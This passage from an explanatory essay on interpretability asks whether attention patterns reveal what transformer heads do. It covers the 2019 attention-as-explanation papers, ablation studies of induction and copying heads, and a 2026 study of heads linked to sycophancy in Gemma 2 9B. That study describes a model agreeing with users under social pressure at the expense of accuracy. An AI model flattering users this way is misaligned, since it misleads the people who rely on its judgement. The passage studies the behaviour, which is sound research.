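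They then changed the attention weights and kept the hidden states fixed. In one test they shuffled the weights, and in another they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. On one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01 for positive sentiment. The score was still 0.01 when they moved most of the attention to "was".

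It is easy to see why such alternatives exist. With two possible answers, the prediction depends on a single sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

Here *α<sub>t</sub>* is the attention to word *t*, *h<sub>t</sub>* is its hidden state, *θ* is the classifier's weight vector and *σ* turns the sum into a probability. Suppose *θ* · *h<sub>t</sub>* is −6, −6 and 0 for three words. If the third word gets 0.2 of the attention, the sum is −4.8 whether the other 0.8 goes to the first word or the second. The prediction is the same in both cases, although the heat maps highlight different words.

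In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, so that the weighted average wouldn't be smaller than those the classifier was trained on. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision of their main model, which attends to sentences.

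Researchers ranked items by estimated importance and removed them in that order until the model's decision changed. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order, but in 10 of 16 models, ranking by gradient took fewer than ranking by attention for more than half the documents. They concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied mainly to Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the alternative weights didn't come from the model's own attention mechanism, and that Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each example. With 179 words in an average movie review and only one output number to preserve, a search was almost bound to succeed. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

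Their experiments changed other parts of the setup:

- They forced the attention to be uniform. On two sets of news articles this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01, so those datasets could hardly show whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without any adversary. For some kinds of example it already varied a lot.
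- They trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently, so that one set of parameters had to work for every example.
- They gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation, and measured how much the weights helped it.

The table shows the F1 scores from the last experiment.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie sentences | Movie reviews |
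|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original weights helped much more than the adversarial ones, so they seem to contain real information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still found the weak correlations between attention and other importance measures convincing, and their own adversarial models matched the original model's accuracy with clearly different attention. They thought Jain and Wallace had exaggerated the size of the effect, but that the results should still worry anyone who wants attention to give the only correct explanation of a decision.

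The result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train the same kind of adversary to produce different attention for question answering and inference.

The three 2019 papers are about which inputs explain a decision, not what one component does, and none of them studied a transformer with many heads. A transformer head also outputs a whole vector, so an alternative pattern would have to preserve more than one number to leave everything downstream unchanged. But the hidden-state problem applies directly to transformer heads, as the "windowpane" example shows. Kadem and Zheng read the debate as showing that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervention.

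### A large shift in attention with little effect

A more recent example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026; Shreyans Jain, not the Sarthak Jain of the 2019 paper) tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager praising a project that an employee knows is flawed. They ran each situation under a neutral system prompt and under three personas, one that agreed out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They then compared 96 heads in six layers on measures such as how focused each head's attention was and how much of it went to the description of the persona.

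Head 12 in layer 26 redistributed its attention more than any other head under all three personas. Removing it barely changed the model's outputs, even though its attention pattern would have made it an obvious candidate for a head that drives sycophancy. Jain and colleagues conclude that earlier layers had already put the model into a sycophantic state, and that this state caused the shift in attention.

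That is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence that this head is inert is weaker than it seems. They cite group ablations in which removing the ten highest-priority heads together had only 1.6 to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer. Almost any single head would look unimportant on that scale, and a backup could also have hidden a real contribution. They give clearer evidence for two other heads, which they had expected to be specific to approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. Zeroing either one changed the predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.00025, compared with 0.001 to 0.018 for the layer-22 heads they list.

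A head's attention pattern doesn't show how strong its output is. Under each persona, head 10 in layer 22 moved an extra 0.22 to 0.23 of its attention to the persona description, but its output was weaker than under the neutral prompt. An attention plot alone would suggest that the head was moving more information about the persona.

Conversely, none of the study's six measures flagged head 7 in layer 30, but ablation identified it as the most specific to sycophancy. This label is based on the effect of zeroing a head divided by the effect of replacing its output with an average. The ratio needs careful interpretation, because a head that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt would be expected to have a high one. Zeroing the head also disrupted the warm persona 2.34 times as much as it disrupted the other two on average, which is better evidence of specificity.

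### A probe that ignored what the head writes

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training examples cause an induction head to form. They studied four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example pushes a model toward a measured behavior. To check the estimates, they reran parts of training with the highest-ranked examples removed or duplicated.

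The method needs a probe, a formula that defines the behavior. The main probe measured how much the head's output raised the logit of the token it should copy, on repeated random sequences, so it depended on the query, key, value and output matrices. A QK-only probe measured only prefix matching, and the examples it selected did less to promote the induction head than those selected by the main probe.

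This is good evidence that prefix matching leaves out part of what makes an induction head, especially since Chen and colleagues mainly tracked the heads' development with a score based on attention alone, which should have favored the QK-only probe. But they show the gap only in a plot and don't estimate its size. The test is also indirect. It shows that the full probe is better for finding useful training data, but someone inspecting a finished head might still identify it correctly from its pattern.

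Chen and colleagues used a QK-only probe from the start for heads that attend to the previous token. They defined these heads by where they attend, so the probe covered the whole definition. An induction head must also copy, so a QK-only probe would cover only part of its definition.

### Attention scores and copying scores

Feucht and colleagues measured how well attention predicts a head's effect by giving every head in a model two scores for each kind of copying. The attention score was how much the head attended to the next token to be copied, or to the last token of the next word. The causal score was how much more likely the copied text became when they moved the head's output from a prompt containing the repetition into one where they had replaced the earlier copy.

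In Llama 2 7B, the correlation between heads' attention scores and their causal scores was 0.63 for copying tokens and 0.44 for copying words. Attention therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation in causal scores for tokens and 19% for words. The correlations were statistically significant in all four models, but Feucht and colleagues describe the scatterplots as "quite noisy". They had weighted the attention by the length of the value vectors, so attention to the first token that has little effect on a head's output is unlikely to explain most of the noise.

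Some of the noise probably comes from the causal scores. One head's word-copying score was about ten times the next highest, and a single extreme value can strongly affect a correlation. The attention score for words also misses some relevant attention, since a model that has predicted "windowpane" early might attend to "p". Still, attention seems much better for finding candidate heads than for determining what any one of them does. Similarly, Kadir and Sonntag chose their visual heads by attention, and steering those heads worked no better than steering random ones.

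Some heads don't fit neatly into either group. Head 2 in layer 11 had the third-highest score for copying tokens but also attended to the ends of words, including "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether that is a token or a word.

### Reading the pattern and the weights together

People who favor direct inspection can reply that these cases count mainly against reading the pattern alone. They have always held that a head's role includes both a QK circuit and an OV circuit. The sycophancy study measured where each head attended and how strong its output was, but not what the output contained. Chen and colleagues got better results when they included the value and output matrices, as proponents of this view would expect. The correlations in Llama 2 7B likewise relate a causal effect to attention and the length of the value vectors, but not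 to what the heads would write.

Two studies also support the reply. Wang and colleagues distinguished the name movers from the heads that counteract them by passing the names through each head's OV circuit. Chen and colleagues checked their attention score by zeroing an induction head in the smallest Pythia model. They measured how far the logit of C fell on sequences of the form A B C … A B, and the two measures ranked their training runs in the same order. But they had chosen this head because it was the model's strongest induction head, so the measures were more likely to agree than they would be for a head with an unclear pattern.

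Reading both circuits would correct the second and third rows of the table at the start of this section. The OV circuit and the value vector at "Mary" show that one head writes almost nothing and that the other lowers the name's logit. But the two circuits look the same in the first, fourth and fifth rows, because those heads differ only in how other components respond. To tell those heads apart using only weights, a researcher would also have to read the later layers.

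A head's weights also don't show what the vector at the attended position contains. A table of the OV circuit's effects on single tokens might list its effect on "ane" but not on the whole word "windowpane". Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the residual stream at each name after the first feed-forward layer, but they had to know which vectors to use. The best evidence about the word-copying heads came from moving their outputs into another translation prompt, which changed the meaning of the answer.

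### Errors that each method catches

Ablation reveals when a head has been credited for information that nothing later in the model uses. It also finds heads that a search through attention patterns would miss, such as the one in layer 30 of Gemma, and it can correct a search that picks the wrong heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, many heads chosen by their attention patterns were mostly attending to the start of the text.

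Inspecting a head's attention pattern catches errors that come from treating its ablation score as a description of what it does. A head that reads the previous token and a head that finds an earlier match can have the same ablation score, but they attend differently when the prompt puts those two targets in different positions. If zeroing a head does a lot of damage and the head nearly always attends to the start token, its pattern suggests that the model needs a constant output from it. Published inspections of GPT-2 small are also the reason to doubt that Huang's five heads perform induction.

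A score of zero can be just as misleading. The head with a backup in the last row of the table looks useless when a researcher removes it alone, but its attention and OV circuit show that it copies "Mary". The researcher would then have reason to look for a second head that also copies "Mary" and remove both. If removing both still gave a score of zero, the researcher could check whether a later layer cancels the first head's output.

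Reading a head's attention pattern and ablating the head can both lead to the same error if the researcher uses the same prompts for each. For example, when prefix matching is measured on a repeated sequence of 25 random tokens, a head that always attends 24 positions back could look like an induction head in its attention pattern, OV circuit and ablation score. Its query-key weights might reveal the difference in a small model, but in a large one it would be easier to change the length of the repeated sequence and check whether the head still attends to the right token.
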